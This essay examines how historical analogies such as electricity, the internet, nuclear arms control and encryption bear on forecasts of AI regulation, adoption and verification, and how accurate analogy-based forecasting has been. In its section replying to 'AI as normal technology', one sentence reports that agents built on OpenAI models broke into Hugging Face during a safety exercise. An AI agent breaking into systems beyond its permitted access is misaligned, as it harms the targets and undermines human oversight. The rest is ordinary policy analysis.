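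They also give social media recommendation algorithms as a case where this didn't work, since regulators have been slow to act on the harm that critics attribute to them. Investigators can usually find out whether a fault in the car caused a crash, but researchers still disagree about how social media affects its users. A forecaster who accepts this explanation should expect early and fairly effective rules where AI causes visible accidents, and late ones where the harm is spread thinly over millions of people.

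### The internet and the Collingridge dilemma

Governments paid for the early internet but left most of its rules to engineers. As Vermeer recounts, the US Defense Department funded the first research contracts, and the National Science Foundation later ran a national network that carried much of the traffic. The foundation encouraged commercial customers to join, then handed its network to private companies in 1995. Private bodies such as the Internet Engineering Task Force set the technical standards, mostly through open documents called Requests for Comments. The task force once refused a US government request to change its protocols so that officials could lawfully intercept communications.

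Most laws about the internet's effects on society came much later. The European Union's main privacy regulation began to apply in 2018, 23 years after the American network went private. The EU's Digital Services Act, which covers harmful content online, dates from 2022.

The British scholar David Collingridge described the underlying problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in 1980. When a technology is new, its design is easy to change, but nobody knows which harms to design against. Once the harms are clear, so many people and businesses depend on the design that changing it is slow and expensive.

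Vermeer's example is the Domain Name System, which converts website names into the numerical addresses that computers use. A different design might have made it harder for authoritarian governments to censor the internet. But the engineers who built the system in the 1980s were trying to connect a small research network, and by the time censorship was an obvious problem, practically every website and browser relied on it. Vermeer suggests that people with other perspectives might have foreseen some risks and settled on different trade-offs, but he takes no position on whether stronger government control would have made the internet better or worse.

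The dilemma may be milder for AI. Vermeer notes that the internet's early developers saw no overt risks to human safety or national security, whereas people have discussed such risks from AI since the beginning. AI developers also replace their leading models every few months, which gives them many chances to correct a bad design. But the data centres, contracts and working habits that develop around the models will be harder to change, and nobody can recall a model once its weights are public.

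Early warnings also help only if they are about the right harms. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) argues that many of AI's effects are unforeseeable, and that institutions should prepare to react quickly instead of relying on prediction.

### What the general-purpose school predicts

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing products that use them, and adopting those products. Even if invention speeds up greatly, companies still have to build and test products, and customers still have to reorganise their work. Safety concerns slow the process further in areas such as medicine. One hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, seemed accurate in its maker's tests but missed two thirds of cases in actual hospitals. It had learned partly from whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics,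 which wouldn't help patients who needed a warning before the doctor acted. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will keep spreading slowly wherever mistakes like this have serious consequences.

They also predict that non-proliferation measures, such as licences for building powerful models or bans on open weights, will work poorly. The knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread, and falling costs let more and more organisations build them. Governments would therefore have to coordinate more closely than they ever have and make their controls harsher every year. If the controls did succeed, many products would depend on a few models and share their weaknesses, much as huge numbers of computers in the 2000s were vulnerable to the same worms because they all ran Windows.

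In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding applies the idea of slow diffusion to competition between countries. He argues that the countries that gained most from past industrial revolutions were the ones that spread general-purpose technologies throughout their economies, even if somebody else had invented them. The United States did this before the First World War, helped by a large supply of ordinary engineers. Japan led the world in several electronics industries in the 1980s but spread computing less widely, and it never overtook the American economy.

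Ding's theory, applied to AI, implies that competition between the United States and China will last for decades and depend heavily on how many ordinary firms use the technology. If so, keeping the best models from a rival for a few months would achieve little. But his theory is about economic power, and a few months could matter a great deal if the model helped its owner attack computer networks.

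### The reply: faster progress and earlier harm

*AI is not normal technology*, a response posted on the forum LessWrong, accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first but denies that this puts AI in the same category as past technologies. We would see slow early adoption if AI were like electricity, but we could also see it if AI were something new that had only just begun to spread.

AI is also improving faster than the earlier technologies did. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, it answered questions in a chat window. Less than four years later, agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Narayanan and Kapoor don't think the speed of invention itself matters much, because they expect AI's harms to come mainly from deployment. The Hugging Face attack is a problem for this view, because it happened during a safety exercise and didn't depend on any customer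 adopting the agents.

The journalist Derek Thompson makes a related objection in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026). He agrees that AI is changing the labour market slowly. But its abilities can surprise even its developers, and he thinks the resulting dangers could justify government restrictions on what companies release.

In their reply, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Narayanan and Kapoor concede that an attacker can do harm without waiting for organisations to adopt AI. Slow adoption therefore supports their forecast about jobs but not their optimism about misuse, which depends on whether AI helps defenders as much as attackers. They argue that it can, because programs that find software flaws automatically have far outperformed people for years, and defenders made good use of them even though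 attackers could download the same tools. They admit that on the early internet, 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites.

The essay also mentions dynamite. Terrorists' use of it was one reason governments expanded surveillance, although most buyers were presumably miners and builders. A technology used mostly for ordinary purposes can therefore provoke an unusual government response if a few people do enough damage with it.

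Narayanan and Kapoor would prefer governments to invest in resilience, meaning society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. Governments could, for example, help hospitals and power companies find and fix weaknesses in their software. But they expect this to be politically difficult in the United States, because it requires legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, while restricting a company may need only an order from the executive branch. They published this in May 2026, and in June the Commerce Department restricted access to two Anthropic models, then lifted the order after 18 days. Their account of why restrictions tempt governments fit this case better than a simple forecast that existing regulators would adapt.

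### How fast is AI spreading?

Narayanan and Kapoor suggest tracking the speed of adoption, because regulators could act too late if AI spread very quickly. The Census Bureau, which surveys firms every two weeks, has the longest official American series on AI adoption. The share of firms using AI rose from 3.7 percent in autumn 2023 to 5.4 percent in February 2024, according to Fortune's *How many companies are using AI, really?* (2024). Allen calculates in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026) that the share grew by 68 percent in the year to September 2025.

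Those figures aren't comparable with the latest ones. Until November 2025 the Bureau asked only about AI used to produce goods or services, but it now asks about any business function, according to a Federal Reserve note (2026). The new wording caused part of the apparent jump that autumn. On the new question, Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* reports a rise from 17.3 percent in early November 2025 to 24.6 percent in late September 2026. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis had put the share at about 22 percent over the summer.

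To see what this pace implies, suppose that adoption follows the S-shaped curve common for new technologies. If *p* is the share of firms using AI, such a curve raises the quantity

ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*))

by the same amount every year. It was −1.56 in November 2025 and −1.12 in late September 2026, a rise of about 0.5 a year. At that rate half of firms would use AI around the end of 2028, and 70 percent would in 2030. A straight line through the same two figures gives late 2029 and early 2032. Either way, AI would reach 70 percent of firms within about ten years of ChatGPT's launch, compared with four decades for electricity in American homes.

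The comparison is biased in AI's favor, because wiring a house costs far more than trying a chatbot, and because it compares households with firms. A projection from less than a year of data could also be badly wrong. Still, adoption has been quite predictable so far. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 18 percent of firms used AI and 22 percent expected to within six months, based on survey answers from November 2025 to January 2026. By the summer, about 22 percent were using it.

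Other measures give very different impressions. In the table below, the figures for adults come from the Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy, Accessible Data* (2026), and those for large firms come from Willison's *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (2026). Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries for *Firm Data on AI* (2026). OpenAI reported the ChatGPT figures.

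| Measure | Finding | Forecast it favours |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's weekly users | 100 million in November 2023, 800 million in October 2025 | Fast spread |
| US adults using generative AI outside work | 36% in August 2024, 50% in November 2025 | Fast spread |
| US firms with at least 250 employees using AI | 40.7% in October 2026 | Fast spread, in large firms |
| All US firms using AI | 17.3% in November 2025, 24.6% in September 2026 | Gradual spread, though faster than electricity |
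| Executives' own use of AI | 1.5 hours a week on average | Gradual change |
| Executives reporting no effect on jobs or productivity in three years | About nine in ten | Gradual change |

Measures of how much people use AI, and to what effect, support Narayanan and Kapoor, although counts of users mostly support their critics. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* says generative AI reached nearly 53 percent of the population within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet. Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected to such comparisons, because computers were expensive and many people who try a chatbot rarely use it. They cite a study in which 40 percent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for at most 3.5 percent of working hours.

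None of these figures measures how quickly AI is being adopted for the consequential tasks that Narayanan and Kapoor care most about. Kent Applied reports that AI use in American health care and social assistance rose from 18.1 to 27.6 percent over the same eleven months, faster than in the economy as a whole. This doesn't necessarily contradict Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction of slow adoption where mistakes are dangerous, because a clinic that uses AI to write invoices counts the same as one that uses it to diagnose patients. To test the prediction, the Bureau would have to ask which decisions AI makes and whether a person checks them.

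### What the first binding laws show

The European Union's AI Act is the most ambitious attempt so far to regulate AI before its harms are clear. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, with the strictest duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring. After ChatGPT appeared during the negotiations, legislators wrote much fuller rules for the developers of general-purpose models. Lawmakers had started early but did not foresee the product that would soon dominate the subject, as we would expect from the Collingridge dilemma.

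The act came into force in August 2024. Its bans on a few practices took effect in February 2025, and its duties for developers of general-purpose models took effect in August 2025. Most of the rules on high-risk uses were due on 2 August 2026. According to the National Law Review, an amendment that came into force six days before that date postponed them to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. The same amendment added a ban on AI-generated intimate imagery from December 2026, so legislators could still act quickly against a specific harm that people had already suffered.

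The postponement fits the forecast that regulation will be slow. It fits less well with the idea that governments will mainly regulate uses, because the rules on uses were delayed while the duties for model developers began on time.

American states have regulated both. California's governor vetoed a strict bill on the largest models in 2024, then signed a milder one in 2025. Since January 2026, California has required the biggest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents to the state. New York passed a similar law, which WXXI News says takes effect on 1 January 2027. Neither law fits the electricity precedent well, because both regulate developers regardless of their customers' industry.

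Illinois provides better evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's view. One of its laws, in force since January 2026, forbids employers from using AI in ways that discriminate and requires them to tell workers when AI influences decisions such as hiring. Another, from August 2025, bars AI from providing therapy. The state's existing civil-rights and professional-licensing agencies enforce these laws.

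All of this came sooner than the precedents suggest. California's law took effect about three years after ChatGPT's launch, whereas the first national wiring code came 15 years after Edison's power station. ChatGPT is the fairer match for the power station because both brought an existing technology to paying customers. Counting from the AI research of the 1950s would make lawmakers look much slower. A forecaster who expected AI to go unregulated for as long as the internet did would already be wrong about the date, but less wrong about strictness, since the California and New York laws mostly require companies to disclose and report.

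Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, suggests a test that could separate the two schools. AI is continuing the pattern of earlier technologies if laws, schools and labour markets adapt to it within years, and breaking with that pattern if it overwhelms them within months. So far lawmakers have had the years they needed, except in computer security, where officials issued an emergency order. The next clear date is December 2027, when the European Union's rules on high-risk uses are due to apply. If the EU enforces them then, mostly through existing national regulators, that will support the electricity analogy. If it postpones them again while tightening the duties on developers, governments will be treating the models themselves as the thing to control, which the history of electricity gave little reason to expect.

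## Which features made a technology controllable

AI resembles both electricity and the atomic bomb in some ways, but the two suggest opposite forecasts for it. A forecaster can avoid choosing between them by comparing technologies on specific features, such as whether they took rare equipment to build and whether an outsider could recognise their military use. The forecaster then identifies the features that went with successful control in the past and checks whether AI has them.

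### Vermeer's four technologies

Vermeer rates nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering on four features: whether the technology poses security or safety risks, whether it is dual-use, whether high costs keep most competitors out, and whether it involves controllable physical assets. Nuclear technology has all four. Encryption poses risks and is dual-use, but it is cheap to develop and involves few physical assets to control. The internet runs on equipment that governments can control, but nobody saw serious dangers in it at first, and competing became easier over time. Genetic engineering in 1975 was risky and involved physical material such as cell cultures, but competing in it was fairly easy, and Vermeer doesn't count it as dual-use.

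Vermeer also discusses whether people agree about the risk and whether governments or private groups lead development. Governments led the development of nuclear technology, and Hiroshima, later bomb tests and accidents such as Chernobyl convinced the public that it was dangerous. He thinks people may never fear AI in the same way, because the scenarios for an AI catastrophe are less detailed and private companies have driven development, mainly for commercial uses.

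His forecasts for different kinds of AI come with conditions. For AI that is dangerous, expensive and physically traceable, his model is an agency like the IAEA. He thinks this might work only if governments agree on the danger, which he doubts they will do when the risks are speculative or ambiguous. For low-risk AI, he would ideally leave the rules to private standards bodies, with governments funding research that companies find too risky. For AI that is dangerous but cheap to build, he would rely on trusted organisations such as the US National Academies to get developers to agree, but he warns that this may be impossible when the dispute is about ethics as well as safety.

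He also thinks a moratorium on AI research is unlikely to succeed without agreement on the risks, though he accepts that an alarming incident could change this. The incidents of summer 2026 were a partial test of this and led to separate pauses but no joint one.

Vermeer counts the internet, like nuclear technology, as mostly a success. He defines a failure as a bad outcome that results from a breach of existing controls, and the early internet had few controls to breach. By that standard, a technology that nobody tries to restrict can hardly count as a failure. A forecaster who wants to know whether dangerous uses of AI will spread needs a stricter measure.

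### Catching cheats without exposing secrets

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue that rival states can agree to limit a weapon even if the technology is dual-use, since every modern arms control deal limits something with a civilian use. In their theory, the chances of an agreement depend on how easily military uses can be told apart from civilian ones (distinguishability) and how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology (integration).

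Distinguishability depends on how a technology looks, how people develop it, where they deploy it and how quickly they could convert it to military use. If the civilian and military versions look alike, the other side needs better intelligence or more intrusive inspections to catch cheating. Integration determines how much else those inspections would reveal. An inspector checking for banned battleships in a shipyard could also learn about other naval and commercial vessels, whereas an inspector in a uranium plant learns little about the rest of a country's forces.

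Agreement should be easiest for weapons that are distinguishable and have a narrow use. If a weapon is hard to distinguish but has a narrow use, states can accept intrusive inspections. If it is distinguishable but widely used, they can rely mostly on their own intelligence. Vaynman and Volpe place weapons that are both hard to distinguish and widely used in a "dead zone", because any inspection good enough to detect cheating would also expose too many secrets.

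To test this, they listed 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or weapon platforms in the modern era. Some had changed over time, so they divided the list into 29 episodes and studied whether these information problems had obstructed negotiations.

| | Narrow use | Wide use |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish | 2 episodes; both led to agreements | 16 episodes; many agreements, with few or restricted inspections |
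| Hard to distinguish | 6 episodes; nuclear and chemical agreements with inspections, but none on early rockets | 5 episodes; the only agreement was the Biological Weapons Convention |

Their best evidence comes from technologies that changed category. In 1964 the superpowers discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. The Soviet space programme used the same boosters and launch sites as the missiles, so the Americans wanted to inspect both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s the Soviets had moved their missiles into underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still took off from open pads. The Americans stopped demanding inspections, and the SALT agreements followed. Better spy satellites and a more equal balance of forces also helped, but an American intelligence estimate from 1971 attributed the improvement to differences between the missiles and the space rockets.

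Weapons in space became harder to control between the 1960s and the 1980s. In 1967 the superpowers agreed to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit. The United States accepted the ban without inspections because its officials were confident they could recognise an orbiting bomb. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite and repair it could also sabotage it, and armies and companies depended on satellites for many more purposes. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. The Soviets wanted a ban to include the American Space Shuttle, and the Reagan administration said that inspections could expose sensitive information.

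Vaynman and Volpe put AI in the dead zone because any sign of a system's military purpose would probably be hidden in its code, and because AI is likely to become part of many weapons and products. They expect agreements to fail even if the rivals become equally strong and want restraint. They suggest regulating how states behave instead of what they possess.

Their test is weaker evidence about AI than it first appears. They excluded technologies that only support or improve other weapons, such as microprocessors and electricity, because states have had little reason to limit them. But in their 2025 chapter for the collection by Kreps and colleagues, they describe AI as this kind of technology. The theory may still apply to AI, but none of the 29 episodes involved one.

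The 2025 chapter also treats distinguishability as something governments can change, as they did by putting missiles in silos. Requiring military AI to run on separate hardware could have a similar effect. Without such rules, the authors expect AI to make other weapons harder to recognise. A crewless freighter fitted with missile launchers could look like any other cargo ship, so states might no longer be able to limit warships without intrusive inspections.

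### How much states want the weapon

Vaynman and Volpe set aside how badly governments want to keep a weapon, but Scharre and Lamberth (2022) make this central in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*. They argue that states find control desirable when a weapon's "perceived horribleness" outweighs its military value. A weapon can seem horrible because it causes needless suffering, kills indiscriminately, makes war more likely or threatens the people in power. They give military value the most weight, as do Sean Watts and Rebecca Crootof in the earlier studies they build on.

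Control also has to be feasible. States need a clear line between what they may and may not do, a practical way to comply, a way to check that others are complying, and agreement from everyone whose participation is necessary. Control is more feasible when fewer countries have to agree. The ban on permanently blinding lasers draws a simple line and has worked very well so far. Limits on submarine warfare failed after states found them impractical to follow in wartime.

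Scharre and Lamberth conclude that a ban on all military AI is probably infeasible but that limits on particular uses may be possible. A rule that humans must decide whether to launch nuclear weapons does well on their criteria. The rule is simple, only the nuclear states have to agree, and none of them would give up much. Checking compliance would be very hard, but Presidents Biden and Xi agreed on the principle in 2024. Limits on autonomous drones would be harder to achieve, since the drones are useful in battle and many countries can make them.

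### The cases side by side

In the table below, the five weapons technologies' ratings for recognising harmful use and for wide use follow Vaynman and Volpe. Most of the other ratings for nuclear material, recombinant DNA, encryption and the internet follow Vermeer. The remaining ratings are judgements based on the history of each case, and another forecaster could reasonably change some of them. The last three rows rate AI on the same features and give a forecast instead of an outcome.

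| Case | Costly to develop | Something physical to control | Outsiders can recognise harmful use | Widely used | Agreement on the danger | Who led | Outcome or forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear material | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | Governments | Inspections; ten states built bombs |
| Long-range missiles from 1970 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Governments | US-Soviet limits, later with inspections |
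| Anti-satellite weapons from 1970 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Governments | No agreement |
| Chemical weapons | Partly | Yes | No | In industry, not in armies | Yes | Governments | Ban with inspections; some violations |
| Biological weapons since 1953 | Partly | Very little | No | Yes | Yes | Governments | Ban without inspections; huge Soviet violation |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | No | Yes | No | No | Yes | Scientists | Pause held; funding rules followed |
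| Encryption | No | No | No | Yes | No | Governments, then companies | Controls delayed its spread, then mostly ended |
| Internet | Less over time | Yes | No | Yes | No | Governments, then companies | Private standards; most laws came late |
| Electricity | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | Companies | Safety codes and regulated utilities |
| AI as chips | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | Companies | Leaky national controls; foreign inspections unlikely |
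| AI as model weights | To train, not to copy | No | No | Yes | Partly | Companies | Some control before release, very little after |
| AI as a hosted service | Yes | Yes | No, but the provider often can | Yes | Partly | Companies | National rules for providers |

No single feature explains the outcomes. Governments agreed that biological weapons were dangerous but never set up inspections. Satellites and their launchers were physical and expensive, but talks on anti-satellite weapons failed. Foreign inspectors did gain regular access to nuclear material, chemical plants and eventually long-range missiles. All three involved something physical to count, an agreed danger and a narrow military role. Of these features, AI chips clearly have only the first, since they are physical objects that can be counted.

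### A forecast for chips

Whether chips belong in the dead zone depends on what inspectors would need to see. In their 2025 chapter, Vaynman and Volpe reject an "IAEA for AI" because checking a large model would probably mean disclosing its algorithms, training data and planned uses. Only counting chips and reading records of large training runs would reveal less. If armies also kept their AI work in separate buildings, inspecting a civilian data centre might be more like inspecting a nuclear plant.

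The 29 episodes give a rough idea of how much this matters. Two of the six narrow but hard-to-distinguish episodes led to regular inspections, and none of the five in the dead zone did. Because the numbers are so small, it is safer to add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each group:

P(inspections) = (successes + 1) ÷ (episodes + 2)

This gives 3 ÷ 8, or 38 percent, if chips count as narrow, and 1 ÷ 7, or 14 percent, if they are in the dead zone. Most of the episodes lasted for decades, so the chance of inspections by 2035 should be much lower. States also give AI security a low priority, as Baker noted, which makes inspections even less likely. Export controls will most likely remain the main restriction on chips, smuggling will continue, and the United States and China probably won't be routinely inspecting each other's data centres by 2035.

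### A forecast for model weights

Model weights share most of encryption's features, except that the largest models are expensive to train. A hospital or an army can use the same file. Vermeer warns governments against any policy that depends heavily on controlling the distribution of weights. He also points out that non-proliferation came to rely on controlling materials because a leaked nuclear secret could never be recovered. Once weights are published, governments can likewise control only the hardware.

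*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) adds that arms control is harder to sustain when many actors can get the technology and one defection encourages others. Both problems apply to open-weight models, since a single developer can release one to the whole world, and its rivals may then see less reason to hold theirs back. Some governments will probably delay or prevent some releases, but none is likely to remove a popular model from circulation once it is published.

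### A forecast for hosted services

A model that customers can use only over the internet is more like electricity from a power company, because both come from a few large suppliers whose equipment is hard to hide. The model's provider can also read customers' requests and refuse to answer them, which a power company can't do.

Disclosure is a smaller problem for national regulation of hosted AI, because a government can demand records from a company in its own country without showing them to a rival. This should make hosted AI the easiest form to regulate nationally. Governments will probably add more reporting duties like those in California and the European Union, and checks on who can use the most dangerous abilities. Cutting off a popular model will be harder to sustain, as the American order of June 2026, which lasted 18 days, suggests.

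Companies will probably make many of the important decisions before governments do. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) argue in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* that leading laboratories can alter global security faster than governments can design regulations, and that their choices about releasing models can directly affect the risk from weapons of mass destruction. Rules for hosted services also won't stop a user from switching to an open model that is good enough.

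### Where the frameworks disagree

These researchers measure success differently, as their views of the Biological Weapons Convention show. Scharre and Lamberth, who look at whether states restrained themselves, list the ban on biological weapons among the most successful agreements, despite violations. Vaynman and Volpe call it a flawed institution because of its verification problems, and count it as support for their theory. Their theory is hard to refute because both a failed negotiation and a signed but unverifiable treaty fit the dead zone. If the United States and China signed an AI treaty without inspections and both complied, Scharre and Lamberth could call it a success, while Vaynman and Volpe could say they had expected its weaknesses.

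Researchers also disagree about biotechnology. Vermeer treats the 1974 pause as a success and says there was physical material to control, but Vaynman and Volpe put biotechnology since 1953 in the dead zone. Both could be right, because Vermeer considers research that scientists wanted to make safe, not biological weapons. For AI, this suggests that developers may agree on safety practices for their own laboratories even if governments can't agree on limits on military use.

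The frameworks differ most over what would have to change before governments accepted limits on military AI. If military value is the main obstacle, a government may accept limits on an AI weapon once the weapon proves unreliable or provokes retaliation. Vaynman and Volpe argue that military value can't explain why talks on anti-satellite weapons failed even though both superpowers saw the danger of an arms race. On their account, governments would also need a way to tell military AI from civilian AI.

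### More features than cases

Comparing features prevents a forecaster from taking one analogy too far. Someone who likens AI to encryption will expect controls on chips to fail along with controls on model weights. Someone who prefers the nuclear analogy may expect published weights to be as easy to contain as plutonium. With the table, a forecaster can judge chips and weights separately and see which changes should alter a forecast, such as armies moving their AI onto distinct hardware.

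But the researchers chose and rated these features after they knew how the cases had turned out. Vaynman and Volpe describe chemical and biological weapons in nearly the same terms, as specialised military items whose civilian counterparts are widespread. They then class chemical technology as narrow and modern biotechnology as widely used, which matches the outcome, since only the chemical weapons treaty got inspectors. The rise of molecular biology may justify the difference, but it isn't obvious that a forecaster in 1970 would have rated the two technologies that way. The researchers reduce this problem for rockets and satellites by using intelligence reports from the time.

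There are also too many features for so few cases. Suppose that six features have nothing to do with success, and that each of four technologies has each feature with a probability of one half. There are 16 possible patterns of yes and no for each feature, and two of them separate the successes from the failures perfectly, one with yes for every success and one with no. The chance that at least one useless feature does so is

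1 − (7 ÷ 8)⁶ = 55 percent

In Vermeer's comparison, encryption is the clearest failure. It is the only technology without controllable physical assets, and the only one where government and industry agreed about the rules early on but later stopped agreeing. Which of these mattered more cannot be determined from his cases. This matters for AI because chips are physical, but governments and companies still disagree about the danger. Adding the missile and satellite talks provides less evidence than two independent cases would, because the same two superpowers conducted both.

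A fairer test would be to rate AI now and wait for the outcome. If Washington and Beijing agreed to intrusive inspections while their military and civilian AI still ran on the same hardware, Vaynman and Volpe would be wrong about the dead zone. If the two governments separated the hardware before reaching an agreement, the theory would have passed a test that it could not have been fitted to.

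## How accurate forecasts from analogy have been

A forecaster who compares cases carefully can still be wrong, and few researchers have measured how often. The main experiment covers eight conflicts, most of them disputes over pay or business. Scholars of foreign policy have focused more on how leaders choose analogies, and their findings help explain why a forecaster might want a stricter procedure.

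### How leaders choose analogies

*Analogies at War* (Khong 1992) examines the American decisions in 1965 to fight in Vietnam. Khong argues that officials used historical analogies to help define the problem, judge the stakes, and estimate which options would work and what might go wrong, and not only to justify decisions they had already made.

President Johnson's advisers had several analogies for Vietnam, which implied different forecasts. The Munich agreement of 1938, in which Britain and France let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia, suggested that giving way would lead to a larger war. The Korean War suggested that the United States could save South Vietnam if it escalated gradually and avoided a war with China. The French defeat at Dien Bien Phu in 1954 suggested that the Americans would lose too. George Ball, a senior State Department official, pressed the French comparison, but the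 Korean one had more influence.

According to Khong, leaders tend to pick an analogy for its "superficial similarities" to the present situation. Hornstein (2021), in *Afghanistanization*, uses this finding to explain why the Obama administration compared Afghanistan with Vietnam. Khong also argues on psychological grounds, in *Analogies at War*, that once leaders adopt an analogy, they tend to keep it and ignore evidence against it. Vietnam is a single war that ended badly for the United States, so we can't use it to estimate how often analogies mislead. It does show that knowing several relevant cases isn't enough if officials have already settled on one.

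Officials make the same mistake in less dramatic decisions. In *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*, Green and Armstrong (2004) suspect that people find one analogy that supports their forecast and then stop looking. When the US Environmental Protection Agency approved an oil refinery at Eastport, Maine, it relied on a comparison with Milford Haven, a British oil port. Critics pointed out that Milford Haven hadn't been operating long enough to prove it was safe. In 1996 a supertanker ran aground near Milford Haven and spilled 70,000 tonnes of crude oil.

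### Green and Armstrong's eight conflicts

Green and Armstrong designed a procedure called structured analogies to make people search more widely for similar cases. An administrator describes the target situation and recruits experts, preferably at least five. Each expert lists as many similar cases as possible, notes how each resembles the target and differs from it, and rates the similarity from 0 to 10. The expert also matches each case's result to one of the target's possible outcomes. The administrator then derives the forecast using a rule fixed in advance, usually taking the outcome matched to the highest-rated case.

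To test the procedure, researchers emailed specialists in conflict and forecasting short descriptions of eight real conflicts, with three to six possible outcomes for each. The conflicts included a nurses' pay dispute, a hostile takeover, and a quarrel between neighbouring countries over a dam. They disguised the conflicts where necessary and discarded answers from anyone who recognised one. Some experts simply chose an outcome, while others used structured analogies.

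For the takeover conflict, one expert rated three analogies: a bank takeover at 8, a merger of government agencies at 4 and a merger of facilities at 3. The highest-rated analogy, the bank takeover, matched the outcome "succeeded at about the original offer price", so that became the forecast. This conflict was especially hard to forecast. Experts using structured analogies got one forecast out of twelve right, and experts without them got none right.

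The table gives the percentage of correct forecasts, averaged across the eight conflicts. The student figure comes from a companion paper, *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (2004), and the role-playing figure from a separate comparison by Green.

| Method | Number of forecasts | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | – | 28% |
| Students' unaided judgement | 169 | 29% |
| Experts' unaided judgement | 106 | 32% |
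| Structured analogies, all experts | 97 | 46% |
| Experts who gave one analogy | 53 | 38% |
| Experts who gave two or more | 44 | 56% |
| Two or more, with direct experience of the closest | 23 | 60% |
| Students acting out the conflict | 105 | 62% |

Unaided experts were right much less often than people expect. Audiences at Green and Armstrong's talks guessed, on average, that experts would be right 45 percent of the time.

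Structured analogies beat unaided judgement in seven of the eight conflicts and did worse in the nurses' dispute. The biggest gain came in the dam dispute, where 92 percent of forecasts from analogies were right, compared with 50 percent for unaided experts. Without that conflict, structured analogies would average 39 percent and unaided judgement 29 percent, which is a smaller lead.

The researchers didn't assign experts to the methods at random. The structured-analogies group included only people who could think of an analogy, and the researchers counted the 44 forecasts from those who couldn't as unaided. This sorting probably didn't give the method an advantage by removing less knowledgeable people from its group, because those 44 forecasts were slightly more accurate than the rest of the unaided ones.

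The 60 percent figure is much less certain. If we treat the 23 forecasts as independent, the margin of error is about 20 percentage points either way. People who can recall two cases, one of them from their own lives, may also be better forecasters to begin with.

Experts with at least five years' experience in conflict management did slightly worse than those with less. Direct knowledge of the earlier case seemed to matter more. Forecasts were right 49 percent of the time when based on analogies that the experts or people close to them had lived through, compared with 37 percent for analogies known only second-hand. Most people who forecast AI governance know the Baruch Plan or the missile treaties from reading about them, so the 37 percent figure is more relevant to them. It is only five points higher than the figure for unaided experts.

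The experts also gave their own predictions after rating their analogies. In 22 cases the predictions contradicted the analogies, and only 25 percent of those predictions were right. The fixed rule, applied to the same experts' ratings, would have been right 45 percent of the time. These experts usually had no new evidence beyond the description they had already read, whereas Johnson's advisers were ignoring new evidence from a war in progress, so the result doesn't necessarily conflict with Khong's warning about leaders who won't let go of an analogy.

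### Acting out the conflict

Green's role-playing method did as well as the best group of experts. Students took the parts of the people involved in a conflict, and their decisions served as the forecast. The 105 forecasts required 492 participants because each one needed several players. Game theorists got only about one in three forecasts right.

Green and Armstrong suggest that conflicts are hard to predict because the parties keep reacting to one another, often in ways too complicated to think through. In role-playing, people can act out some of those reactions. This could help predict a single negotiation, such as a meeting between American and Chinese officials about AI incidents, but it is less promising for predicting a decade of regulation, during which the technology will change and new governments will take office.

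### Later tests have been weaker

Later researchers have mostly tested a simpler version of the method, in which the experts make the final forecast themselves. This version omits the fixed rule, which was one of the more useful parts of the original.

Nikolopoulos, Litsa and colleagues (2014), in *Relative performance of methods for forecasting Special Events*, asked 55 experts to predict the results of two government programmes in a European Union country, one that subsidised laptops for students and one that taught parents about internet safety. Twenty experts used unaided judgement and twenty used analogies. On average, analogies reduced the error by 8.4 percent, though the abstract of the published version (2015) gives 5.1 percent.

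The whole 8.4 percent gain depends on one of the five questions, which asked how many weeks it would take for half of the eligible students to join the laptop scheme. On the other four questions, the average error was 72 percent with analogies and 65 percent without them. The experts recalled only about one analogy each, so they may not have had much to compare.

Groups did better in this study. Ten experts who revised their forecasts after seeing anonymous feedback from the others cut the error by 27 percent, and five who met over dinner to agree on a forecast cut it by 54 percent. The dinner group also discussed analogies, and all its members had high expertise, so we can't tell whether the meeting, the analogies or the expertise helped. Green and Armstrong had found no gain when experts using structured analogies consulted other people.

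In *Relative performance of judgemental methods for forecasting the success of megaprojects*, Litsiou, Polychronakis and Karami gave MBA students a disguised description of a space mission and asked how many of its objectives it would achieve. Working alone, 22.6 percent chose the right range, and 27.3 percent did two days later, using analogies. These percentages fit 12 correct answers out of 53 and then 12 out of 44, so the improvement may have come entirely from fewer people taking part. Of the groups, 57.1 percent chose the right range, but there were at most eight groups. Everyone answered the study's other two questions correctly, so only this one could show a difference between the methods.

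Training people to use analogies may help more. *Superforecasting reality check* (Katsagounos, Thomakos and colleagues, 2020) reports that additional training in structured analogies improved forecasting. In large forecasting tournaments described in *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting*, training improved accuracy by 6 to 11 percent a year. That training taught volunteers to consider several reference classes, but also to combine predictions from different sources and avoid overconfidence, so we can't attribute the whole improvement to analogies.

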